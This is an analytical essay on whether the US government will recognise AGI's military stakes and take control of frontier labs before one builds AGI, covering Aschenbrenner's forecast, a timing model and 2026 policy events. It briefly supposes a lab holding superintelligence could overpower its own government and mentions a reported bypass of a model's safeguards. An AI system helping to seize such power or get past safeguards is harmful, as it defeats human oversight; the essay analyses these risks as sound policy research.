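# Whether governments can recognise the stakes of AGI before a private lab builds it

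## The forecast of state takeover and the timing it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, although definitions vary. The organisations closest to building it are frontier labs, the private companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many forecasters expect governments, especially the United States government, to take control of AGI development from these companies once officials grasp its military importance. This forecast assumes that officials will grasp that importance, and be able to act on it, before a private lab builds AGI.

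### Degrees of state control

A government can gain power over a lab in many ways short of owning it. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of policy levers, each ranging from light to heavy. Officials might first require labs to report their largest training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), then require approval before each run, then license developers, and in an extreme case ban the work. They might also place permanent liaisons inside the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, or appoint directors and executives, as the US government did at the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. They might even fold the labs into a federal agency.

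The forecast is about who has the final say over a lab's most capable systems. *Soft control* is government influence through contracts, testing, security rules, export controls or equity stakes that leaves the final say with the company. *State takeover* is any arrangement that gives the government the final say, whoever owns the company. *Nationalization* is state takeover by ownership, the strongest form. Cheng and Katzke's term "soft nationalization" covers both soft control and some forms of takeover. A reporting duty is soft control, while a government majority on the board is takeover even though the shareholders keep their shares.

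Some measures are hard to classify. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI* (2026), mentions proposals for golden shares, which would let a government veto company decisions that threaten public safety. If the veto covers only a model's release, the lab can still use the model internally as it likes. That is a large gap, because the technology's first important use may be AI research inside the lab.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

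The best-known version of the takeover forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that, by his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company considered this a leak. He then founded an investment fund and published a 165-page series of essays, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*.

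Aschenbrenner (2024), in *IV. The Project*, expects the mood in Washington to become sombre "somewhere around 26/27". By then, he predicts, leading scientists, executives and officials will be converging on the view that AGI is close. Frightening demonstrations will help convince the rest, perhaps by showing an AI system that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs could do the same. Officials will ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and some form of government project will follow. He dates the project to 2027 or 2028 at the start of the chapter and to "late 26/27/28" further on. After that, he expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very fast, to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans,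 to arrive by 2030.

Aschenbrenner imagines contracts like those between the Defense Department and Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud companies. Neither requires literal nationalization. The labs would merge into the joint venture more or less voluntarily, Congress would fund it, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. An ordinary defence contract would give the government only soft control. But his forecast is a state takeover, because he also puts the US government "at the helm" and wants superintelligence under a public chain of command.

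He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet much of the chapter argues that a government project is the only sane option, because private firms cannot keep out foreign spies and no chief executive should command a weapon of this power. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recommends nationalisation on different grounds, arguing that the labs' founders promised to serve humanity but now guard the interests of investors. The forecast of a takeover has to be judged separately from such recommendations, which can be sound even if no government follows them.

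Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in fast progress. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* (2026) lists Anthropic among his hedge fund's largest bets. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* reports that, in his investor letter of November 2026, he predicts Anthropic's model Claude will automate 95% of the company's research by November 2027. He expects a "civilization of alien geniuses" to follow by 2028, "barring a regulatory ban".

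### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the case for takeover runs as follows.

1. AGI gives great military power to whoever holds it.
2. Governments will see this.
3. Governments that see it will take control of AGI development.
4. They will do so in time.

The conclusion is that governments will control AGI, and private labs will not. Forecasters usually leave the fourth premise unstated.

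Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War of 1991 to support the military premise. A US-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that a similar gap would open if AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, and that a lead of only months could be decisive if progress were fast enough.

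All of this concerns superintelligence. He writes in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* that AGI itself would in some sense be "a more efficient version of what we already know". His argument that AGI will lead to superintelligence depends on automated research. He extrapolates that AI systems could do the job of an AI researcher by the end of 2027. Labs could then run perhaps 100 million researcher-equivalents, which could make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He names obstacles, including scarce computing power for experiments and the difficulty of automating the last tenth of a researcher's job. He guesses that automating this last tenth would delay progress by only a couple of years. If he has underestimated these obstacles, the military premise becomes true well after AGI arrives.

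To support the premise that governments will see the stakes, Aschenbrenner relies mostly on his expectation that leaps in capability will alert Washington and Beijing. The claim that governments will then take control has drawn more argument. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026) adopts the working assumption that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law, invoke emergency powers and seize technology it considers vital. A commenter on the *Soft Nationalization* post likewise suspects that a very worried government would overcome the legal and economic obstacles and end up with full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it.

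Cheng and Katzke disagree, at least about the form state control would take. They expect officials to combine less drastic measures and to treat total nationalization as a last resort, because the industry has more than $1 trillion of private funding, its leading labs are closely tied to some of the largest corporations in the world, and American policymakers tend to believe that private competition produces the country's technological lead. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) similarly describes an escalation in which the government first gains visibility into the labs, then requires its permission for some training runs and releases, and then draws the labs into defence and intelligence work. It would seriously consider formal seizure only if those stages failed or a crisis broke out.

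This weakens the forecast less than it might seem, since the stronger measures already give a government the final say. But it does affect the timing, because a government that escalates one step at a time may take years to reach those measures.

The first three premises could all be true without a takeover following. Officials might recognise what AGI means for military power and resolve to take charge. But while they draft the legal authority and look for people who can run the programme, one lab's systems could become strong enough for the lab to refuse. One could reply that "will take control" means "will succeed in taking control", but then the third premise contains the timing assumption and needs separate evidence for it.

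Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He leaves open whether officials will see what is happening a couple of years ahead or only in the middle of the intelligence explosion. He expects lateness to cause chaos and stolen secrets, but never considers that it might make the state takeover fail. "If a lab developed literal superintelligence tomorrow, of course the Feds would step in," he writes. Yet the same chapter warns that the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly stage a coup against the US government. If that is right, federal officials could step in only with the lab's consent.

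### The timing objection

The timing objection holds that governments will recognise the stakes of AGI and respond too late for state takeover to happen or to matter. The objection can be stated precisely using four quantities.

- *R* is the date of recognition, when officials with authority to act believe that AGI may come soon and would shift power between states, and treat that belief as a ground for action.
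- *L* is the response time, from recognition to working control. It includes the decision, the legal authority, the staff and the institution.
- *A* is the date on which a lab reaches AGI.
- *D* is the date on which the same lab has decisive capability: AI strong enough that its holder could prevail over, or hold off, every rival, including its own government.

Takeover comes before AGI if *R* + *L* is earlier than *A*, and before decisive capability if *R* + *L* is earlier than *D*.

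These two tests can give different results. Suppose Washington recognises the stakes in January 2027, within Aschenbrenner's range, and needs eighteen months (an illustrative figure) to gain working control, which then begins in July 2028. Suppose also that AGI arrives in December 2027, his date for AI systems that can do AI research, and decisive capability in December 2029, close to his date for superintelligence. The takeover fails the test against *A* because it comes seven months after AGI, but passes the test against *D* because it comes seventeen months before decisive capability.

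This result depends on the gap between *A* and *D*, the window after AGI. Aschenbrenner mainly expects the step from automated researchers to superintelligence to take a year or at most a few years, but he allows that it might take a few months. If it took four months, decisive capability would arrive in April 2028, and the same government acting at the same speed would fail both tests. The window matters most if officials come to believe in AGI only when they see it. *R* then falls on or after *A*, so no response can come before AGI, and the outcome depends on whether the government can act in what remains of the window.

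The answer also depends on the definition of AGI. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed his audience to the era of AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If he was right, *A* has passed without a state takeover. Aschenbrenner's test is whether AI can do the work of an AI researcher, and an older survey that Lawfare cites against him put the chance of automating that work at 50% only by 2060. A comparison of *R* + *L* with *A* is meaningful only if it uses one definition throughout.

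The response time, *L*, can also vary. Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent is the Covid pandemic, when American leaders went from dismissing the danger to closing the country and appropriating more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. Fear can evidently shorten *L* a great deal, at least when the response consists of things governments already know how to do, such as spending money and closing public places.

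His other precedent, the atomic bomb, is less encouraging. Einstein's letter warning of a bomb reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. No private firm got the bomb first during that delay, because none was building one and the physicists needed the state's money. The AI labs don't need state money. La Nación puts the planned 2026 investment of the largest American cloud and AI companies at $660 billion to $725 billion, against about $36 billion in today's money for the entire Manhattan Project. AI development continues while officials decide what to do, whereas work on the bomb largely waited for them in 1940. The takeover forecast therefore depends on officials acting before a lab builds AGI, an assumption that the analogy with the bomb obscures.

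Widespread concern does not guarantee a quick response. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), notes that even after a Democratic landslide to which anger about AI contributed, an AI bill still needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the more general point that an intelligence explosion would require decisions on a far shorter timescale than institutions were designed for. *L* depends on human procedure, while AI research may itself reduce the time available to complete that procedure.

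The four quantities also affect one another. An alarming incident can both bring *R* forward and shorten *L*, and a government that restricts training while it prepares a takeover may push back both *A* and *D*.

### Three senses of "too late"

In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reported the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" to act before it is too late. Such warnings can refer to three different failures.

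A government that gains control after *A* is too late to direct the development, because the lab has already decided how to train the system, what behaviour to train into it and how carefully to guard it. Officials can still decide who uses the system and for what. Washington is in this position in the example above. Aschenbrenner worries about this kind of lateness, and wants a couple of years before the intelligence explosion to tighten security, prepare officials and build a functioning merged lab.

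If *R* + *L* falls after *D*, the government is too late to take control and the lab can refuse. The government may still get the final say, but only if the lab chooses to give it.

A government can also take control too late to change the outcome. Suppose that in March 2028 Chinese intelligence copies the lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to run it. The American takeover in July 2028 still succeeds, well ahead of decisive capability, but if its purpose was to keep China from getting AGI, it has already failed. This deadline depends on why officials want control and is not fixed by *A* or *D*. To prevent theft they may have to act before AGI exists, whereas to prevent a coup by the lab they have until *D*.

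## What it means for a government to recognise the stakes

The response time starts at recognition, so a loose definition of recognition could shift the comparison by years. If a speech about superintelligence counted as recognition, *R* might come long before any official had thought about who should command a lab's systems.

### The parts of recognition

A government recognises the stakes of AGI when it believes AGI may come soon, has a view of how AGI would affect the balance of power, has the authority to act on both, and takes an action that requires it to give something up.

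Whether AGI is coming "soon" depends on how long a government would need to respond. An official who expects AGI in 2050 can sensibly leave the matter to a successor. Another official might see a one-in-five chance of AGI within three years and think that working control would take eighteen months to establish. She has a reason to start now, even though she thinks AGI will probably take more than three years to arrive.

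The belief about power is more specific than a belief that AI matters. A minister holds it if he thinks a state with AGI could outmatch a state without it, but not if he only thinks AI will raise growth or improve drones.

Different people in a government have authority over different decisions. In the United States, the president and a few senior officials can commit the executive branch, but only Congress can appropriate money. They may become convinced of the stakes at different times, and a takeover that needs new funding has to wait until both are convinced.

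Recognition has to involve a sacrifice, because officials can talk about the stakes without believing in them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender backed down. CSET applies the idea to governments and companies that want others to believe their stated intentions, but it also helps outsiders judge what officials believe. A defence minister who moves money from submarines to AI security gives better evidence of her beliefs than one who gives a speech. The requirement also matters because a government doesn't start to respond until its beliefs change its decisions.

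Officials can seem to recognise the stakes of AGI when they don't. They can pick up words like "AGI" from the companies that lobby them and apply them to any impressive software. They can fear a single harm, such as AI-assisted hacking, and write security rules for banks and power companies without asking who should command the AI. They can also be enthusiastic about AI as an industry. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) describes the US administration's AI Action Plan as an attempt to shield the industry from hard regulation. A government might do that because it expects AGI and wants to build it first, or only because it wants economic growth.

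The capacity to act is separate from recognition, and affects *L* rather than *R*. A country could have a well-staffed institute for testing AI whose reports the cabinet never reads, or a cabinet that is convinced of the stakes but has nobody able to run a lab.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a president praises superintelligence at rallies and promises that his country will have it first, but never asks for a briefing on it. He has the authority to request one, and it would take an hour. If he thought that a company in his country might soon hold something more powerful than the nuclear arsenal, he would want to know which company, how soon, and who guards it. His lack of curiosity suggests that he means something much smaller by "superintelligence". That conclusion would change if he had left the matter to a national security adviser who did ask these questions and could commit him to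 a policy.

An intelligence analyst in the same government is sure that AGI is two years away and would undermine nuclear deterrence. Her paper on this gets no further than her head of division. She holds both beliefs, but her government has not recognised the stakes. The physicist Leo Szilard was in a similar position when he saw early that an atomic bomb was possible. Aschenbrenner recounts in *Situational Awareness* that people mocked Szilard's appeals for secrecy. *R* falls on the day someone with authority accepts the analyst's conclusion, which may be years after she reached it.

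Suppose a legislature alarmed only about jobs passes a tax on automation and an expensive wage-insurance scheme. It has authority, it bears real costs, and its members may well think that AGI is close. But they have no view about military power, and their laws don't change who commands the labs' best systems. The tax might slow investment and so delay *A*, even though *R* has not occurred.

Finally, a cabinet may be fully convinced of the stakes and still leave development to private companies. Its ministers have heard the assessments, debated a takeover and rejected it. They may think that a state project would drive away the best researchers, or they may not trust a future government with sole command of AGI. They still pay for guards at data centres and accept lost trade from tighter export controls on chips. This government has recognised the stakes without taking control, so evidence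 that a government recognises them is not enough to show that it will take over.

### Gradual and sudden recognition

Aschenbrenner describes two ways officials might come to this view. One is a gradual consensus. Many scientists at first doubted that an atomic bomb was possible, then changed their minds as experimental results came in, and the government acted once most of them were convinced. He expects the same to happen with AGI as predicted capabilities turn into working systems. The other is a sudden shift in officials' beliefs after an incident or demonstration that serves as a warning. He forecasts a combination of the two.

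The route to recognition affects the timing. While a consensus is forming, departments can hire specialists and draft plans before the president is persuaded, so part of the work is already done at *R*. But slow change also lets officials get used to each step, and a capability that would have alarmed them three years earlier may by then be an office tool. With a sudden shift, the date of recognition depends largely on luck. The event that triggers it might come two years before AGI or be the first public use of AGI. In both cases, most of the time needed to respond still lies ahead.

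### The Covid comparison

Aschenbrenner's example of a sudden shift is the American response to Covid in early spring 2020. He recalls that at the end of February he thought hospitals were about to collapse, while the mayor of New York was still dismissing fears of the virus as racism and encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. The fall in the stock market made many people take the danger seriously. He calls the shutdown and emergency spending that followed "late, crude, blunt", but dramatic. He expects companies worth $10 trillion to make people take AI seriously, as the market crash did with Covid.

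A dramatic but late response may not be enough for AI. A late lockdown still saves lives by preventing further infections, but a takeover attempted after *D* may achieve nothing. Covid was also hard to hide once hospitals began to fill, whereas AI developers, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, have strong commercial incentives to withhold information about what their systems can do.

The tools were different too. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the responses to Covid, the 2007–08 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, and conclude that crises speed up the use of existing mandates and procedures but rarely create new ones. In 2008 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury already existed and had powers they could stretch. Officials who panicked about AGI would have no comparable agency with experience of running a frontier lab.

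After the Covid emergency, the US government was much slower to deal with a possible source of the next one. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), argues in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that warning events would do little to change government policy on AI. The discussion under the post focuses on gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The US government was still funding such work after Covid. About five years after the outbreak, President Trump was preparing a crackdown, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. Taking over an AI lab because of what its next system might do is closer to this kind of prevention than to a lockdown.

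Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answers in a comment that Covid is only one example and that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Another commenter suggests the slow spread of nuclear weapons as such a success. Kokotajlo therefore sees some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments will handle AGI risk sanely. But sane conduct requires more than recognising the stakes. A government that seized the labs to race ahead recklessly would have recognised the stakes without acting sanely.

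In another comment on the post, LawrenceC points out that governments find it easiest to do things they have a template for, such as spending on computing power or imposing sanctions on rivals. A frightened Congress might therefore vote to spend money on chips. That would be a costly action, but it could bring *A* closer without giving the government any control.

### Whether security officials could miss it

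Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), thinks governments will notice in time to exert some control. He grants that elected politicians may miss the implications until it is too late, but he thinks it impossible that everyone in national security will, because their job is to watch the balance of power, they are more analytical than politicians, and evidence will accumulate before AGI arrives. He expects them to alert the politicians. He also cites how quickly states moved to control nuclear weapons, missile technology and cryptography once their importance was obvious, though he acknowledges that the attempt to control cryptography failed.

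The reply is that states have neglected other dangers and opportunities that were just as well publicised. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014, and for years afterwards governments reacted little as companies announced that they were trying to build AGI. After Covid, governments did little of the cheap and well-understood work that would prepare them for another pandemic, such as improving ventilation or developing vaccines in advance. Those who make this reply also mention nuclear fusion and SpaceX's plan to settle Mars. These examples are weaker, because officials had reason to doubt that either would succeed soon, and the US government does buy SpaceX's launches.

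The fusion example suggests how security officials could misjudge AGI. They might know the labs' claims well but discount them as marketing, as they would another promise of cheap fusion power. They would then not believe that AGI could come soon, however closely they watched the balance of power.

Research on policy agendas helps to judge between the two sides. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that policy emerges from three separate streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government develop ideas and solutions. The political stream contains conditions such as the national mood. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that an issue gets onto the agenda when the streams join during a *policy window*, an opportunity that is often brief. "Policy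 entrepreneurs", people who invest time and resources in a change, help to join the streams by linking their preferred solution to a problem that already has attention.

According to Commons Library's summary of Kingdon's work, policy windows close when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, key people leave or no single alternative emerges.

If Kingdon is right, knowledge inside the security agencies is not enough. An analyst who is convinced of the stakes may wait years for a policy window, and when one opens, other people will compete to define the problem. After an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, one adviser will call it a failure of cyber defence and another a Chinese threat. Only some descriptions lead to the question of who controls the labs. Most importantly, the advocates of control need a plan ready, and Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "scarcely any attention" had gone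 into how a government AGI project would work.

This fits the pandemic case well, since the window that opened in 2020 closed before governments had done much about prevention. It also means recognition can lapse. Officials who were convinced in March may be out of office or busy with a war by September, and the response then stops before it produces working control.

But DeLeo and colleagues report complaints that scholars apply Kingdon's terms loosely and without shared definitions. Of the 334 applications from 2014 to 2022 that they examined, 27% concerned health, 25% governance and 13% the environment. Kingdon devised the framework to explain how issues reach the agenda. A president who acts in secret with a few advisers needs fewer allies than a legislator does, which helps Herd's case. He is probably right that some security officials will see the stakes early, but it is much less certain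 that the people who can order a takeover will share that view, and keep it, before a warning event forces a decision.

### Signs of recognition

An observer can look for actions that officials would be unlikely to take without both beliefs.

| Sign | Evidence of recognition | Weaker evidence that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Money moved from other programmes to securing, testing or running the most capable systems | Subsidies for the AI industry, or chatbots for government offices |
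| Clearances | Security clearances for lab researchers, and officials with access to unreleased systems | Clearances for contractors who sell ordinary software |
| Binding rules | Penalties for labs that hide what their internal systems can do | Voluntary pledges, or rules about a single harm |
| Staff moved | Senior people who leave other priorities for AGI and report to the head of government | A new title for someone already in post |
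| Options for control | Legal advice, named managers and rehearsals for taking over a lab | Proposals from outside that no official requested |

The last row, a plan to take over a lab, is the most specific sign that a government recognises the stakes. A legislature worried about jobs has no use for such a plan, and neither does a president who likes the industry. The convinced cabinet would have one even after deciding against a takeover. Large budgets are a more ambiguous sign, because a government may also spend heavily out of enthusiasm for the industry.

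The timing of a signal's cost also matters. A public commitment costs a government something only if it later backs down and is penalised for it. In CSET's scheme, the costs of licensing requirements and large testing facilities are built in from the start, while accounting for the chips in data centres imposes costs in the future. What CSET calls reducible costs are high at first but can be offset later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) tested all four types in experiments. Each could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs could do so when it was low. A small testing budget is therefore weak evidence that a government recognises the stakes. Even an expensive programme needs further scrutiny, because the experiments measured what makes a signal credible, not whether the sender was sincere.

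The strongest signs may also be secret. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. An outsider who looked only at public budgets and announcements would have concluded that the US government had not grasped the bomb's importance. Public signs can therefore show that a government had recognised the stakes by a certain date, but their absence does not show that it had failed to.

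## How far US recognition had gone by December 2026

By early December 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order on access to unreleased AI models and appointed a task force named after superintelligence, and Congress had told the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Frontier labs still faced no binding federal rule, and Trump refused to slow AI development. American officials were clearly paying attention to AI, but it is harder to tell whether those with authority to act had recognised the stakes of AGI, because most of what they did in 2026 concerned hacking, military purchasing or the industry's lead over China.

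### The record before 2026

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of powerful AI models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The Cairo Review argues that this made it normal to treat frontier models as more than private assets. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the labs' main government contact for voluntary testing.

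Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". If Biden's officials had begun to recognise the stakes of AGI, that recognition lapsed because different people took over, not because anyone had found that AGI was further away.

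The first official call for a state project came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (Harris and Harris, 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project*). The commissioners evidently thought that AGI mattered to the balance of power, but they could only make recommendations. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how such a project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They concluded in April 2025 that the country was "not pricing in the military implications of superintelligence", which made it hard to justify spending on security.

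Trump's own language was more ambitious by July 2025, when he wrote in the AI Action Plan that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. That phrase alone looks like the belief about power that recognition requires, though in the same sentence he also expected new industries and changes in how people live and work, and he planned to get all of this by speeding up private companies.

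Congress was more specific in Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual Pentagon policy law, enacted on 18 December 2025. The section gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must write a policy for systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and meet at least once every three months. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text.

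Earlier, in July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same deadline (U.S. Congress, 2025). The final law dropped AGI from the committee's name but kept it in the committee's duties. Lawfare points out that Congress didn't define the term.

Section 1535 is good evidence that some legislators took AGI seriously as a defence matter. Congress asked how the Pentagon should adopt advanced AI and defend itself against an adversary who has it. But none of the committee's six duties deals with what the government should do if an American company builds AGI first, including who should command it. The takeover forecast depends on that question of command.

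Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also focused on China. In a March 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, he wrote that AI may soon match or surpass humans at AI research, and asked whether the resulting rapid improvement could give one side "an enduring AI lead over the other" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument. But Banks's list of questions is about Chinese developers, how to detect their secret projects, and how China might sabotage American ones, and none is about American labs as possible rivals to the state.

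Banks also requested a briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans for the committee. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have publicly announced the committee. In June 2026 a House member proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon's AI office, in an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's model Claude was already running in classified government systems when the company and the Pentagon came into conflict over its use in early 2026. Anthropic was willing to support lawful national security work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum to drop these limits. It later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts.

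In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other technology companies to use AI in secret work, including operational planning and weapons targeting. The Saudi newspaper Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* lists SpaceX (which owns the lab xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Reflection. Anthropic was not among them because of the dispute.

The Cairo Review interprets the conflict as a dispute over who decides where lawful and safe use ends. It expects the state's position to harden once a model becomes indispensable, at which point a supplier's veto over military use would become a reason to take control. The Pentagon gave up convenient access to one of the best models to establish that suppliers don't set conditions.

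Officials wanted freedom to use a model they already had, and the consequences of the designation don't show that they were thinking about AGI. If they had expected Anthropic to build AGI within a few years, they would have had a strong reason to stay close to the company, and the designation gave them no say over what it would train next. But they may have wanted to settle the principle before the stakes rose. Other parts of the government were moving in the opposite direction. The Cairo Review notes that by early June, reports suggested the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

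Hegseth's public reasons for wanting AI were more ordinary. In remarks to senators quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, he said the armed forces "absolutely have to stay ahead" and mentioned battlefield awareness and faster targeting, neither of which depends on AGI.

### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic's Mythos model changed US policy. Anthropic claimed that it outperformed humans at some cybersecurity tasks, and released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) reported that by 2 June these included large technology companies and banks, and that Anthropic was adding another 150 organisations. The Cairo Review gives Mythos as the main reason a dialogue on frontier models was under discussion when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May. The Commerce Department also published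 a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, but took it down soon after, while officials argued over how to respond.

A draft executive order leaked on 22 May proposed that labs give the government access to their most capable models 90 days before release. PPC Land reports, citing a consultant, that Trump had planned to sign this version but delayed after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The final order, which he signed on 2 June, cut the window to 30 days. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to the leaked draft, so the shorter window was probably the main concession.

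The 30-day access is voluntary. The order encourages labs to offer it to the government and to some operators of critical infrastructure, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump also ruled out "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models (quoted in Eastern Mirror). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the tasks he gave to agencies. Two of the earliest, due by 2 July, were to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems and of the Pentagon's own systems.

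Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". This reversal is the best evidence in the episode that the administration's concern was sincere. Trump had very publicly scrapped Biden's policy, so restoring part of it seventeen months later was embarrassing, and he probably would not have done it unless he or his advisers had become worried about what the new models could do.

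The officials were worried about cyberattacks, though. The policy statement in the Federal Register (2026) covers protecting government and private computer systems, preventing the theft of American intellectual property and developing the country's AI capabilities. A lab that gives officials a model 30 days before release may also have already been using it internally for months.

### The restriction on Fable 5

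Soon after the June order, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of its Mythos 5 model. According to the Cairo Review, which gives the fullest account, officials told Anthropic they believed they had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, but gave no specifics. Public reports suggested that Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted the officials. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions.

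This was the closest the government came in 2026 to controlling a lab. Officials intervened against a product that its developer considered ready for the public, at most weeks after Trump had disclaimed any power to require approval. The Cairo Review infers that several agencies took part, probably including the National Security Agency, and that they and the companies improvised the decision. Nobody could say which official had the authority to allow or delay a release. Several AI executives reportedly came to believe that the government now expected early access to their models, even though the order called it voluntary.

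The episode shows that officials can act within weeks and without a new institution, at least against a danger they understand. But they only limited who could use a finished model. As far as is publicly known, they didn't restrict Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5 or its training of later models.

In early June, Trump also became interested in public ownership stakes in the leading labs. His administration already owned part of the chipmaker Intel. A stake would be soft control unless it came with a majority of votes or a broad veto.

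### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September the argument was about whether to slow AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, responded on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Trump had dismissed opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

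Trump then chose self-regulation. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence". Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. On the same occasion, Trump issued an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across federal agencies.

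On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Their stated purpose is to keep America ahead in a technology that, Trump wrote, "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

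Clayton's appointment is stronger evidence of recognition than the Force's name. As intelligence director, he can see classified assessments of Chinese AI and has direct access to the president. But he and the other three already held other senior posts when Trump chose them, and the administration has disclosed no budget for the Force.

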